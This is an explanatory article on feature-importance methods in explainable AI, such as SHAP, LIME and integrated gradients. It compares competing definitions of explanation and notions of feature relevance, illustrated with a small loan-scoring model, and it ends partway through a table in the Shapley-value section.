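# Feature importance as explanation: what counts as an adequate account of a model's prediction

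## What it means to explain a prediction by the importance of its inputs

Feature importance is a way of explaining a machine-learning model's output by giving each input a score for how much it mattered to the result. It is part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people, and in some areas of research hardly anyone uses anything else. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a 2026 review, lists 22 studies that applied a dedicated explanation method. Twenty-one used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, and one used LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case; both methods produce importance scores. Whether such scores amount to an explanation depends on what an explanation has to do, and researchers disagree about that.

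### Models, features and scores

A model here is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an output. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes how such a function is usually built. Developers gather examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled with the animal they show. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs are as close as possible to those answers, and the developers check the result on examples held back from training. Each input, such as a pixel, a word or a loan applicant's debt, is called a feature. The output is called a prediction, even when it doesn't concern the future.

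Modern neural networks can have billions of parameters, and nobody can read the reasons for a prediction off them. An invented loan model, small enough to write on one line, makes it easier to see what explaining a prediction involves. It has three yes/no features, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no: J for a stable job, D for low debt, and A for no recent arrears (no recently missed payments). The model computes

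Score = 20 + 30J + 10D + 30JA

and the lender approves every application that scores 60 or more. The last term is a product, so it adds 30 points only for someone who has both a stable job and a clean recent record. Eight kinds of applicant are possible:

| Stable job (J) | Low debt (D) | No recent arrears (A) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | refusal |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | refusal |
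| 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | refusal |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 | refusal |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | refusal |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 80 | approval |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 | approval |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | approval |

Suppose an applicant has a stable job but also high debt and recent arrears, so J = 1, D = 0 and A = 0. The score is 50, and the lender refuses the loan. The prediction is the score of 50, and the refusal is a decision the lender makes by applying the threshold to it.

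An importance score for this case would be a number attached to J, D or A. A set of such numbers for one prediction is a feature attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats attribution as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. It distinguishes this from explanation, a wider category that also includes examples, rules and counterfactuals (descriptions of how the outcome would have differed if the input had been different).

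Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as this applicant's 50, while a global explanation covers the whole model, for instance how much job stability matters across all applicants. Neither can replace the other. In the loan model, arrears make a 30-point difference for applicants with a stable job and none for those without one, so a global ranking that puts arrears near the top would mislead an unemployed applicant about their own case.

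### Where the approach came from and what it promised

Interest in explaining data-driven algorithms goes back at least to the 1990s, or to the 1970s if we include expert systems, which were programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) therefore call the recent surge of work a renaissance. They connect it with a programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, that aimed to develop more explainable models without losing predictive performance and to help people understand, trust and manage them.

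*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the best-known example of how importance scores might be used. In this hypothetical case, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME returns a short list of the patient's symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor who knows a great deal about flu, and perhaps nothing about the model, can compare the list with medical knowledge and decide whether to accept the prediction.

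Ribeiro and colleagues hoped such explanations would help people decide whether to trust a single prediction enough to act on it, and whether to trust a model enough to deploy it. To illustrate the second decision, they gave the example of a real classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out messages. The importance scores for one message gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned an accident of the dataset, which could not be seen from its accuracy. Since LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, developers could run the same check on any model.

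The flu case is weaker evidence than the newsgroup case because it is an illustration, with no real doctor or decision. It also shows a limit of such lists. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes explanations of which attributes a system used from explanations of how it used them, and places importance statistics in the first group. The doctor learns from the list that headache counted towards flu, but not whether it would have counted without the sneezing, or how different the symptoms would have to be for the diagnosis to change.

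Ribeiro and colleagues required an explanation to be intelligible to its audience and to match the model's behaviour on inputs similar to the one being explained. They noted that a list of hundreds of weights would fail the first requirement even if every weight were correct.

### Competing definitions of explanation

Some researchers define explanation in terms of feature importance. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Das and Rad, 2020) defines an explanation as additional information, from the model or an external algorithm, about the "feature importance or relevance" of an input for the class the model assigns to it. Formally, the explanation of an input with *d* features is a list of *d* numbers, one per feature. For an image, it might be a map with one value per pixel, and for a text, a score for each word.

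This definition is precise enough that a program can produce an explanation and anyone can recognise one. But it doesn't mention the reader, and it leaves open why a list of importances should make an outcome less puzzling. It also excludes by definition much of what people ordinarily accept as an explanation, such as a statement of the rule that the lender applied.

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, instead defined explainability by what a person can understand. They reviewed 229 papers and discussed the competing definitions in a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. Under their definition, a system is explainable with respect to some aspect of it, for some addressee, in some context, if and only if an explainer can give information that enables the addressee to understand that aspect in that context. The explainer need not be the system itself.

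A system is therefore explainable only to a particular audience. The formula for the loan score may be all that a programmer needs, but the applicant may not understand it. Conversely, two plain sentences from a loan officer, without any numbers, could satisfy this definition but not Das and Rad's.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions of explanation from software engineering. Some require an explanation to make its audience understand, while another asks only that it contribute to understanding. The paper chooses the weaker wording, on the ground that explaining is usually an exchange that takes several rounds, and adds that an explanation has a goal. It later proposes that the definition also require correctness. Without that requirement, a smooth but false story that convinces listeners they understand would count as an explanation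 if "understand" means only the sense of having grasped something. The definition would already exclude such a story if "understand" implies getting it right.

Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems* reports that ISO/IEC 22989, the standard on AI terminology, defines explainability as a system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. This definition takes the content of an explanation from the importance view and the test of its success, human understanding, from the broader one.

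Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, offer what is probably the most useful way to relate attribution to explanation. They write that computing SHAP values only extracts insights from a model, and that explaining means selecting from those values, displaying them and giving guidance on how to read them. On this account, an attribution is something an explainer uses to make an explanation. The explanation can still fail, because the recipient has to interpret it. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, borrows terms from the study of knowledge management, calling the explainer's part "sense-giving" and the recipient's part "sense-reading", and points out that two people may draw different meanings from the same display. Das and Rad's definition therefore describes fairly well what the common tools produce, but it is a poor standard for judging whether an explanation succeeded.

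### Four readers and their questions

It helps to know who an explanation is for, because different people could ask different questions about the same loan model. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts audiences by what they know and what they want. Developers know the technology but often little about the domain, while operators, such as doctors and bankers, know the domain but often little about the technology. The subjects of a decision, such as patients and customers, typically know little about either. Calderon and Reichart add scientists, who use models to learn about something other than the model itself.

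The developer wants to know whether the model is sound. In the loan formula, a clean payment record does not help an applicant without a stable job. That may reflect a real pattern in past repayments, or it may be an accident of the data, like the word "Posting". One refused application is not enough to tell which, so the developer mostly needs a view of the whole model. Auditors and compliance officers, whom Dhar and colleagues class separately as validators, have similar needs but answer to a regulator or the public.

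A loan officer who can overrule the model must instead decide whether to follow its advice. The officer needs to know what drove this applicant's score to compare it with facts the model never received. For example, the arrears that lowered the score may have come from a bank's clerical error.

The applicant asks "why me?" and "what can I change?" Zhong, who also starts with a refused loan, adds a third question, whether the decision was fair. Räz observes that such a request often contains an unstated contrast. The applicant wants to know why the loan was refused rather than approved, and perhaps only which small changes would have reversed the decision. A complete history of the model, from data collection onwards, would answer "why?" truthfully but would not help the applicant.

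A scientist wants to know what is true of the world, such as whether stable jobs help people repay their loans. The coefficient of 30 on J is a fact about the formula and doesn't settle that question, because a model can predict well from a feature that has no influence on the outcome. Räz distinguishes between understanding a model and using the model to understand something else. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, hold that importance scores can provide insight into the process that generated the data, but only under certain conditions. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make finer distinctions. One investigator may dismiss a feature because predictions are as good without it, and another because intervening on it would leave the outcome unchanged. In their view, the two investigators are asking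 different questions rather than making rival estimates of a single quantity.

Job titles are only a rough guide to the explanation a person needs. A developer who is auditing a model, for example, has the validator's question. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes two users of the same forecasting model: a farmer deciding when to plant may need an explanation of one forecast, while a government body that sets water policy may need a picture of the model's general behaviour. A local method also doesn't automatically suit everyone with a local question. Dhar and colleagues recommend SHAP and LIME chiefly for developers and validators, and counterfactuals for operators and subjects.

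### Four requirements

Practice lags behind these distinctions. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts in language technology. Eight had used SHAP-based methods and seven had used LIME, but only four of the 15 were satisfied that their explanation methods met their goals. In medical research, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review of 169 studies, found an explicit approach to explanation in only 16. It concluded that the presence of SHAP, LIME or importance scores did not by itself show that the explanations were meaningful, stable or useful.

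An adequate explanation has to meet four requirements, and it can meet some while failing others. One is that it must answer a defined question. "How important was debt?" can't be answered until we specify whether it is about the score or the refusal, this applicant or all applicants, and the model's formula or the real world.

The answer must also accurately reflect what drives the model, a property researchers call faithfulness. An explanation of the refusal that sounds like sensible banking but does not match the formula is unfaithful, however helpful the applicant finds it.

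An explanation must be faithful to the model, and its reader must also be able to understand it. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, includes both demands in its four principles for explainable AI, which ask for explanations that correctly reflect how a system produced its output and that individual users can understand. The demands are separate because they call for different evidence. Testing faithfulness involves comparing the explanation with the model, while testing understanding requires observing people.

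Finally, the explanation should lead to a better decision or a usable remedy. It should help the loan officer follow good advice and reject bad advice more often than before, and show the applicant a change within their power that would lead to an approval. Published work seldom meets this standard. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, counted 64 studies that reported explanation methods. Most of them ranked features for the model as a whole, and few connected the ranking to a treatment decision or any other action by a clinician.

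## Five meanings of an important feature

An explanation has to answer a defined question. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats every explanation as an answer to a why-question. Three things define that question: the fact that puzzles the person asking (the topic), the alternatives they have in mind (the contrast class), and what sort of thing would count as a reason (the relevance relation).

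One of his examples is "Why is this conductor warped?" The questioner may wonder why this conductor warped rather than that one, or why it warped rather than keeping its shape. Even once the contrast is clear, the questioner may want to know the events that led to the warping, the standing conditions that allowed it, such as a magnetic field, or its function in the power station. Likewise, blood circulates both because the heart pumps it and in order to carry oxygen to the tissues.

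The contrast also matters in the loan example. The refused applicant had a stable job and scored 50. The job does not help explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, since the same applicant would have scored 60 or 80 with low debt or a clean record. But the job fully explains why the score was 50 rather than 20.

Much of the disagreement about feature importance is about the relevance relation, which is harder to settle. Debt might be relevant because it appears in the lender's formula, because people with high debt default more often, or because debt causes them to default. Any one of these can be true without the others.

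As Lloyd and Anderson (1993) recount in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen had left this relation so loose that almost anything could explain almost anything. Someone could ask why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, choose astral influence as the relevance relation, and accept the positions of the planets as the answer. Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen had already excluded this. On his account, the questioner's interests can select only among factors that are relevant according to accepted science, so he too would reject the astrological question.

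Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) complain in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the inventors of LIME never specified which features it should highlight, so the algorithm itself serves as the definition of feature importance. If whatever a program returns counts as important, its answer can't be wrong. Avoiding this requires a definition of importance that doesn't refer to the program.

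### Five ways to be irrelevant

Raskutti and colleagues supply such definitions by asking when a feature does *not* matter. They borrow the idea from statistics, where a null hypothesis defines the absence of an effect. In their notation, Xⱼ is the feature in question, X₋ⱼ is all the other features, Y is the real outcome and f is the model.

| Notion | Feature j is irrelevant when | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
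| Functional | the model's output never depends on it | f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for some function g and every input x |
| Marginal | it is independent of the outcome | I(Xⱼ; Y) = 0 |
| Conditional | it is independent of the outcome once the other features are known | I(Xⱼ; Y ∣ X₋ⱼ) = 0 |
| Predictive | dropping it costs no accuracy | R₋ⱼ = R |
| Causal | setting it to a different value leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged | P(Y ∣ do(Xⱼ = a)) = P(Y ∣ do(Xⱼ = b)) for all values a and b |

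I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. R is the lowest average error that a model of a chosen type can reach with all the features, and R₋ⱼ is the lowest that such a model can reach without feature j. "Do" means that someone sets the feature to a value rather than observing that it has that value.

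Only the functional notion describes a particular fitted model. The other four describe the population the data came from, although the predictive notion also depends on the type of model and the measure of error. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) similarly distinguishes algorithmic importance, which concerns a fitted predictor, from statistical importance, which concerns the true relationship between features and outcome.

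The functional notion also has a local form, in which a feature is irrelevant to a particular case if small changes to it don't change the output for that case. In the loan model, arrears are globally relevant but locally irrelevant for an applicant without a stable job.

An example van Fraassen takes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright shows how the marginal and conditional notions differ. A university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Sex was therefore relevant to admission in the marginal sense, but roughly irrelevant conditional on the department. Van Fraassen considers "she applied in history" a much more telling explanation of a particular applicant's rejection than "she is a woman", because it makes the other answer irrelevant.

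### When the notions agree and when they separate

Under the right conditions, evidence that a feature is irrelevant in one sense is also evidence that it is irrelevant in another. For example, random assignment makes the marginal and causal notions coincide. If a lottery decides who receives a treatment, recipients do not differ systematically from the rest in any other way, so a difference in outcomes must come from the treatment. Stable jobs are not assigned at random, so an association between jobs and repayment might come from something else that affects both, such as good health.

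The conditional and predictive notions coincide if the chosen type of model is rich enough to represent the true relationship and the error measure is lowest only when the model gets the whole probability distribution right. Raskutti and colleagues give an example where the models are too simple. Let the outcome be the square of X₁, and let a second feature X₂ also equal that square. X₂ is conditionally irrelevant because it contains no information that X₁ doesn't. But a linear model can't square X₁, so it predicts perfectly with X₂ and poorly without it, which makes X₂ predictively relevant for linear models. The notions can also differ under squared error, which is minimized by predicting the correct average, so a feature that affects only the spread of outcomes will look irrelevant.

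The functional and conditional notions agree only if the outcome is a noiseless function of the features, the model is that function, and the other features don't determine the one in question. Some technical smoothness conditions must also hold. The two notions disagree when features are duplicated. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are always equal and the model averages them. Each is conditionally irrelevant because the other supplies the same value, but the model depends on both. For example, it returns 0 for the input (0, 0) and 1 for (2, 0). The data never contain (2, 0), so no amount of data can show which copy matters.

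If a feature is independent of all the others, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance, but the reverse fails. The standard counterexample is the exclusive-or function. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Y is 1 half the time whether the first coin shows heads or tails, so that coin alone carries no information about Y. The same is true of the second coin, but together they determine Y. Each coin is therefore marginally irrelevant, but relevant in the functional, conditional and predictive senses.

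The causal definition makes the first coin irrelevant, because Y has even odds whether the coin is set to heads or tails. Yet turning that coin over reverses Y every time. Raskutti and colleagues list such features as causally relevant when they describe their simulated datasets, which fits what happens in a single case but not their definition. The definition compares distributions over a population, where effects that run in opposite directions for different members can cancel.

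A model can also leave out a cause when the data include the variable through which it acts. Suppose a stable job improves repayment only by raising income. Once a lender knows an applicant's income, knowing about the job adds nothing to the prediction, so the best model can leave it out, even though giving people stable jobs would still raise repayment.

These distinctions also matter for real data. Raskutti and colleagues applied twelve importance methods to data on 461 breast tumours, with 300 molecular features and a model that predicted whether each tumour was ductal or lobular. The features overlapped heavily, and a typical feature's strongest correlation with any other was 0.72. Integrated gradients, a method that targets the functional notion, gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin because the model's predicted probability changed sharply with its level. Knockoffs, a statistical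 procedure for the conditional notion, did not detect that the protein added anything to the other features. The pattern was reversed for one microRNA, which barely affected the model's prediction but received high importance from knockoffs. A laboratory choosing molecules for follow-up experiments could therefore get a different list from each notion. The comparison can't show which method was more accurate, because nobody knows the true answer for these tumours.

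### A feature that helps without being informative

The hardest case for importance scores is a feature that carries no information about the outcome on its own but improves predictions of it. Haufe and colleagues give a minimal example. Let X₂ be independent of the outcome Y, and let X₁ = Y − X₂. Then X₁ + X₂ = Y, so the best model adds the two features and gives them equal weight, even though X₂ is unrelated to Y.

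A faulty scale illustrates this. Let Y be a parcel's weight, X₁ the scale's reading, and X₂ the amount by which the scale reads too low that day. If the scale reads 30 g low, a 500 g parcel gives a reading of 470 g, and adding 30 g recovers the weight. The scale's error alone doesn't help predict the parcel's weight, but it is needed to correct the reading. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another feature.

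In a hypothetical medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A reading that is worrying in a young patient may be normal in an old one, so a good model adjusts for age. Age therefore receives weight in the model even though it is not associated with the disease.

The table below compares the scale's error with two of the earlier cases, assuming the best model for each.

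| Feature | Functional | Marginal | Conditional | Predictive | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scale's error | relevant | irrelevant | relevant | relevant | irrelevant |
| One of the two coins | relevant | irrelevant | relevant | relevant | irrelevant |
| A job that acts only through income | irrelevant | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | relevant |

The job and the scale's error are opposites under every notion of importance. A score that ranks either feature correctly under the functional notion therefore ranks it wrongly under the causal one.

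Ignoring small scores doesn't remove suppressors, because a suppressor can receive more weight than an informative feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a classification problem with two features, only one of which carries information about the class, and whose noise is correlated. In the best linear model, the suppressor's weight is c × s₁/s₂ times the size of the informative feature's, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the amounts of noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. If the correlation is 0.8 and the informative feature has three times as much noise, the suppressor receives 2.4 times the weight.

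It is also unclear what it means for the model to "use" a suppressor. If the scale's error grows by 10 g, the reading falls by 10 g, and the sum stays the same. Haufe and colleagues point out that the model's output is therefore independent of X₂. But if a clerk mistypes the error and leaves the reading alone, the output changes. So the output depends on the value entered for X₂, even though changes in the scale's actual error don't affect it.

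### The statistical association property

Wilming, Haufe and their co-workers turned the problem into a test for importance methods. A method has the statistical association property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are, taken by themselves, associated with the outcome. A marginally irrelevant feature must therefore score zero. This requirement is necessary, but a method could satisfy it and still be wrong in other ways.

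Most popular methods fail because they give non-zero importance to suppressors. Haufe and colleagues list eleven entries that do so, including LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance (which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy) and counterfactual explanations. Three of the entries concern Shapley values: the Shapley value in general, SHAP with marginal expectations and SHAP with conditional expectations. The two forms of SHAP differ in how they fill in features whose values they treat as unknown. The marginal form ignores correlations with the known features, while the conditional form takes them into account but still gives non-zero importance to suppressors.

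The scale example shows why. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added. Here there are two features, the reading and the scale's error, so there are two orders. Adding the error first doesn't change the expected weight, because the error alone carries no information about the parcel. Adding it second corrects the estimate based on the reading. If we would expect a weight of 485 g from a reading of 470 g alone, learning that the scale reads 30 g low raises the estimate to 500 g, a contribution of 15 g. The error's score is the average of 0 and 15 g, or 7.5 g.

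Both common forms of SHAP credit suppressors, but not every Shapley value does. Haufe and colleagues add that the result may depend on the quantity being divided, and Wilming and colleagues derive an exception. If an analyst divides R², a measure of how well a model fits, and computes every step from the single full model, the suppressor's score is exactly zero. If the analyst instead refits a model for each subset of features, as the technique's inventors intended, the score is not zero.

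Some other methods also handle this problem correctly. One, called Pattern, replaces a feature's weight in a linear model with the covariance between that feature and the model's output, which is zero for the suppressor. The successful methods all use the correlations in the training data, while most of those that fail rely mainly on the model. Choosing a simple model doesn't solve the problem, because even the weights of a model as transparent as X₁ + X₂ mislead anyone who reads them as evidence about the outcome.

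Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual uses of importance scores all assume the statistical association property. In the hypothetical flu case, a doctor who sees a feature on LIME's list that they know is unrelated to flu may reject a sound model that was only using that feature to remove noise. An employer who finds that a hiring model gives weight to applicants' sex can't tell whether the model exploits a difference between men and women or corrects for one. A hospital that looks for treatment targets among the high-scoring features of a mortality model may pick a suppressor, and changing it would not help patients.

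Choosing a treatment requires more than the association property. A symptom has that property because it is associated with the disease that causes it, but treating the symptom may not cure the disease. To guide treatment, the scores would have to measure importance in the causal sense.

By this argument, a score alone does not justify these conclusions, but it can still be a useful lead. In the newsgroup example, LIME's weight on the word "Posting" pointed to a real flaw in the classifier, but establishing that the word was associated with one class required counting the training messages. A similar check would have exposed a suppressor, because it would have shown no such association.

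Applied literally, the property also requires a method to give both coins in the exclusive-or example zero importance, because each coin is independent of the outcome, even though the two together determine it. Haufe and colleagues discuss the hope that importance scores might uncover diseases caused by interactions among genes, but a method restricted to features individually associated with the outcome would miss a pure interaction of that kind. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only a linear problem and that complex settings still need a clear definition of importance. They also don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the outcome, and the correct score for imperfect ones is unclear.

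### True to the model or true to the data

A developer could reply to Haufe and colleagues that the model does add X₂, so a correct description of the model has to include it. On this view, the score was never meant to describe parcels or diseases. Haufe and colleagues partly agree. They say that most attribution methods are meant to identify the features a model actually uses, but they object that people then draw conclusions about the world from the results.

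Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both aims are legitimate and call for different versions of the Shapley value. The version they call interventional, the marginal form above, assigns zero importance to any feature the model does not use. The observational version, the conditional form, can assign importance to such a feature if it is correlated with others. They showed this using survey data on 25,535 people and a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it among the features to be scored, the observational version assigned it importance because it was correlated with the inputs.

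Others had argued for one version over the other. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the interventional version for almost every use because using the conditional version means confusing association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for risk management because the interventional version involves evaluating the model on combinations of feature values that never occur.

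Chen and colleagues supported their compromise with two experiments. In one, they trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by importance, replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable because the interventional score in a linear model is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's output changes when the feature moves to its average. The experiment confirms that the score describes the model, but it can't show that an applicant who made those changes would be more likely to repay.

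The other experiment concerned discovery. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one because it gave some credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped more or less arbitrarily. When they applied the interventional version to an elastic net, a related model that spreads weight over correlated features, the model's own weights spread the credit. A scientist can therefore address this problem by choosing a different model.

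A method can be "true to the data" in this sense without satisfying the statistical association property. The observational version spreads credit among correlated features, and the derivations by Wilming and colleagues show that suppressors receive some of it.

Du and colleagues point out another ambiguity in what we can learn from the data. If two instruments record almost the same signal, a measure of what each adds to the other will score both near zero. That score is right for deciding whether one of them is redundant, but wrong for finding where the predictive signal comes from, since it comes from both. Their method converts correlated features into independent components, scores the components and distributes those scores among the original features. They warn against using the resulting scores to choose which features to keep.

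### Which readers each view serves

Developers have the most use for scores that are true to the model. If the sensor that supplies X₂ fails, the model's predictions fail too, even if X₂ is unrelated to the outcome. A developer who wants to cut the cost of collecting data needs the predictive notion instead, because a refitted model might not need a feature that the current model depends on. The loan applicant who asks why the lender refused also needs an account of the model, since the model produced the decision. Whether acting on that account would make the applicant a better borrower is a causal question, which matters for recourse (changes the applicant could make to get a better decision).

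Doctors and loan officers have a harder time comparing importance scores with their professional knowledge, because that knowledge is about diseases and borrowers. It can confirm or contradict a claim about association or cause, but not directly a claim about a formula. They need to know what role a feature plays, for instance that the model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading, and they can't learn that from a single score for age.

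Auditors have to decide in what sense a protected attribute, such as sex, must be irrelevant for a model to be fair. Raskutti and colleagues show that several established fairness criteria correspond to different notions of irrelevance, applied to the model's prediction instead of the real outcome. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be marginally independent of the attribute. Equalised odds requires independence among people with the same true outcome, and counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute not change the distribution of predictions.

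When the attribute is a suppressor, these criteria can conflict with the simple rule that a model must not use it. Suppose that ability is distributed equally among men and women, but assessors mark women down by 10 points. A model that receives both the mark and the applicant's sex can add the points back, and its predictions will satisfy demographic parity. An auditor who requires a zero importance score for sex will object to this model, but removing sex from the inputs would leave every woman's prediction 10 points too low.

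Scientists usually need one of the notions that concern the population, and even "causal" may not be specific enough for them. In experiments that switch off one gene and record the response of others, Raskutti and colleagues distinguish a gene's overall effect from its direct effect. If switching off one gene alters another only through intermediate genes, the first gene has an overall effect on the second but no direct effect. They argue that the direct effect may be the better guide for choosing a drug target.

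## How importance scores are computed from a prediction

Once someone has defined "important", they still have to make five decisions to compute a score for each feature from one prediction: which output to explain, what to compare it with, what counts as removing a feature, how to measure the change, and how to divide the credit when features act together. Software packages have defaults for these decisions, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* observes that users rarely see them.

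### The output and the reference

The refused applicant has a stable job, high debt and recent arrears. We could explain either the score of 50 or the refusal. A clean payment record would have added three times as many points as low debt, but either one would have been enough for approval. Arrears therefore matter more than debt to the score, but the two matter equally to the decision. Many classifiers compute a raw score for each class and then convert it into a probability, so an analyst can similarly choose which of the two numbers to explain.

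The analyst also needs a reference to compare the prediction with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this by analogy with blame. When we blame an outcome on a cause, we implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. They suggest a black image as the reference for networks that recognise objects and, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that represent the words. For tables of data, analysts often use the average over a population instead of a single input.

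Many methods have a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Here f is the model, x the input, x′ the reference, d the number of features and φⱼ the score of feature j. The formula has to include the reference prediction because, without it, the scores for a model that returns 20 for every applicant would have to add up to 20. No feature affects that model's output, so every score should be zero.

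A reference that looks neutral can still produce odd scores. Some methods always give a score of zero to a feature that has the same value in the input and the reference. With a black reference image, the black pixels in a photo of a black cat therefore score zero, even if the classifier relies on them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a finding by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee that switching from a reference of zeros to an average input can reverse the sign of most scores for the same prediction.

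### Slopes and paths

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ, the rate at which the output changes when feature j changes slightly and the others stay the same. If we treat the loan formula as a smooth function, the gradient at the applicant's values is 30 for the job, 10 for debt and 30 for arrears. Analysts often multiply each gradient by the feature's value, which is called Gradient × Input. The scores are then 30 for the job and 0 for debt and arrears, because the applicant's values for those two are 0.

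A feature's gradient can be zero even when that feature accounts for the entire change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input. It then multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

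IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output. Completeness always holds because the scores add up all the small changes in output along the line.

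Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The method needs gradients, so it doesn't work on models made of decision trees. The scores also depend on the path from the reference to the input. Another path would produce the same total but could divide it differently among the features, and even a straight path may pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data.

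### A line fitted around one case

LIME requires no gradients. Ribeiro and colleagues begin by describing the input in terms a person can understand, such as which words a text contains or which patches of an image are visible. The program switches off random selections of these parts, records the model's output for each altered input and fits a simple function to the results. Altered inputs that resemble the original count for more. Formally, LIME looks for the function g that minimises

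Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The sum runs over the altered inputs z, and z′ lists which parts are present in each. D measures the distance from the original input, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance. Ω penalizes complexity in g. Ribeiro and colleagues use a linear g, whose weights are the importance scores, and allow at most K of these weights to be non-zero so that the explanation stays short.

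In the loan model, the weights depend heavily on σ. Suppose we fit a linear function directly to J, D and A. If σ is so large that all eight kinds of applicant count equally, the best fit gives the job a weight of 45, debt 10 and arrears 15. If σ is so small that the fit uses only the refused applicant and the three applicants who differ from that applicant in one feature, the weights are 30, 10 and 30. Arrears get half as much weight with the large σ because half of the eight kinds of applicant have no job, and arrears don't affect their scores.

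Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. The parts it switches on and off may not be able to represent what the model responds to. For example, if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can express that. A model may also be so irregular, even close to the input, that no linear function fits it well. They suggest measuring how well g fits the model's outputs on the altered inputs and reporting the result to the user.

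### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff or a cost among players. In an explanation, the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Adding feature j to S changes the output by v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). Averaging this change over every order, as in the scale example, gives:

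φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j in a random order.

For the refused applicant, take as the reference a population in which each feature is independently 1 half the time. The average score is 20 + 15 + 5 + 7.5 = 47.5. If we know only that the applicant has a stable job, the expected score is 20 + 30 + 5 + 15 = 70. The other combinations follow in the same way:

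| Known about the applicant | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.5 |
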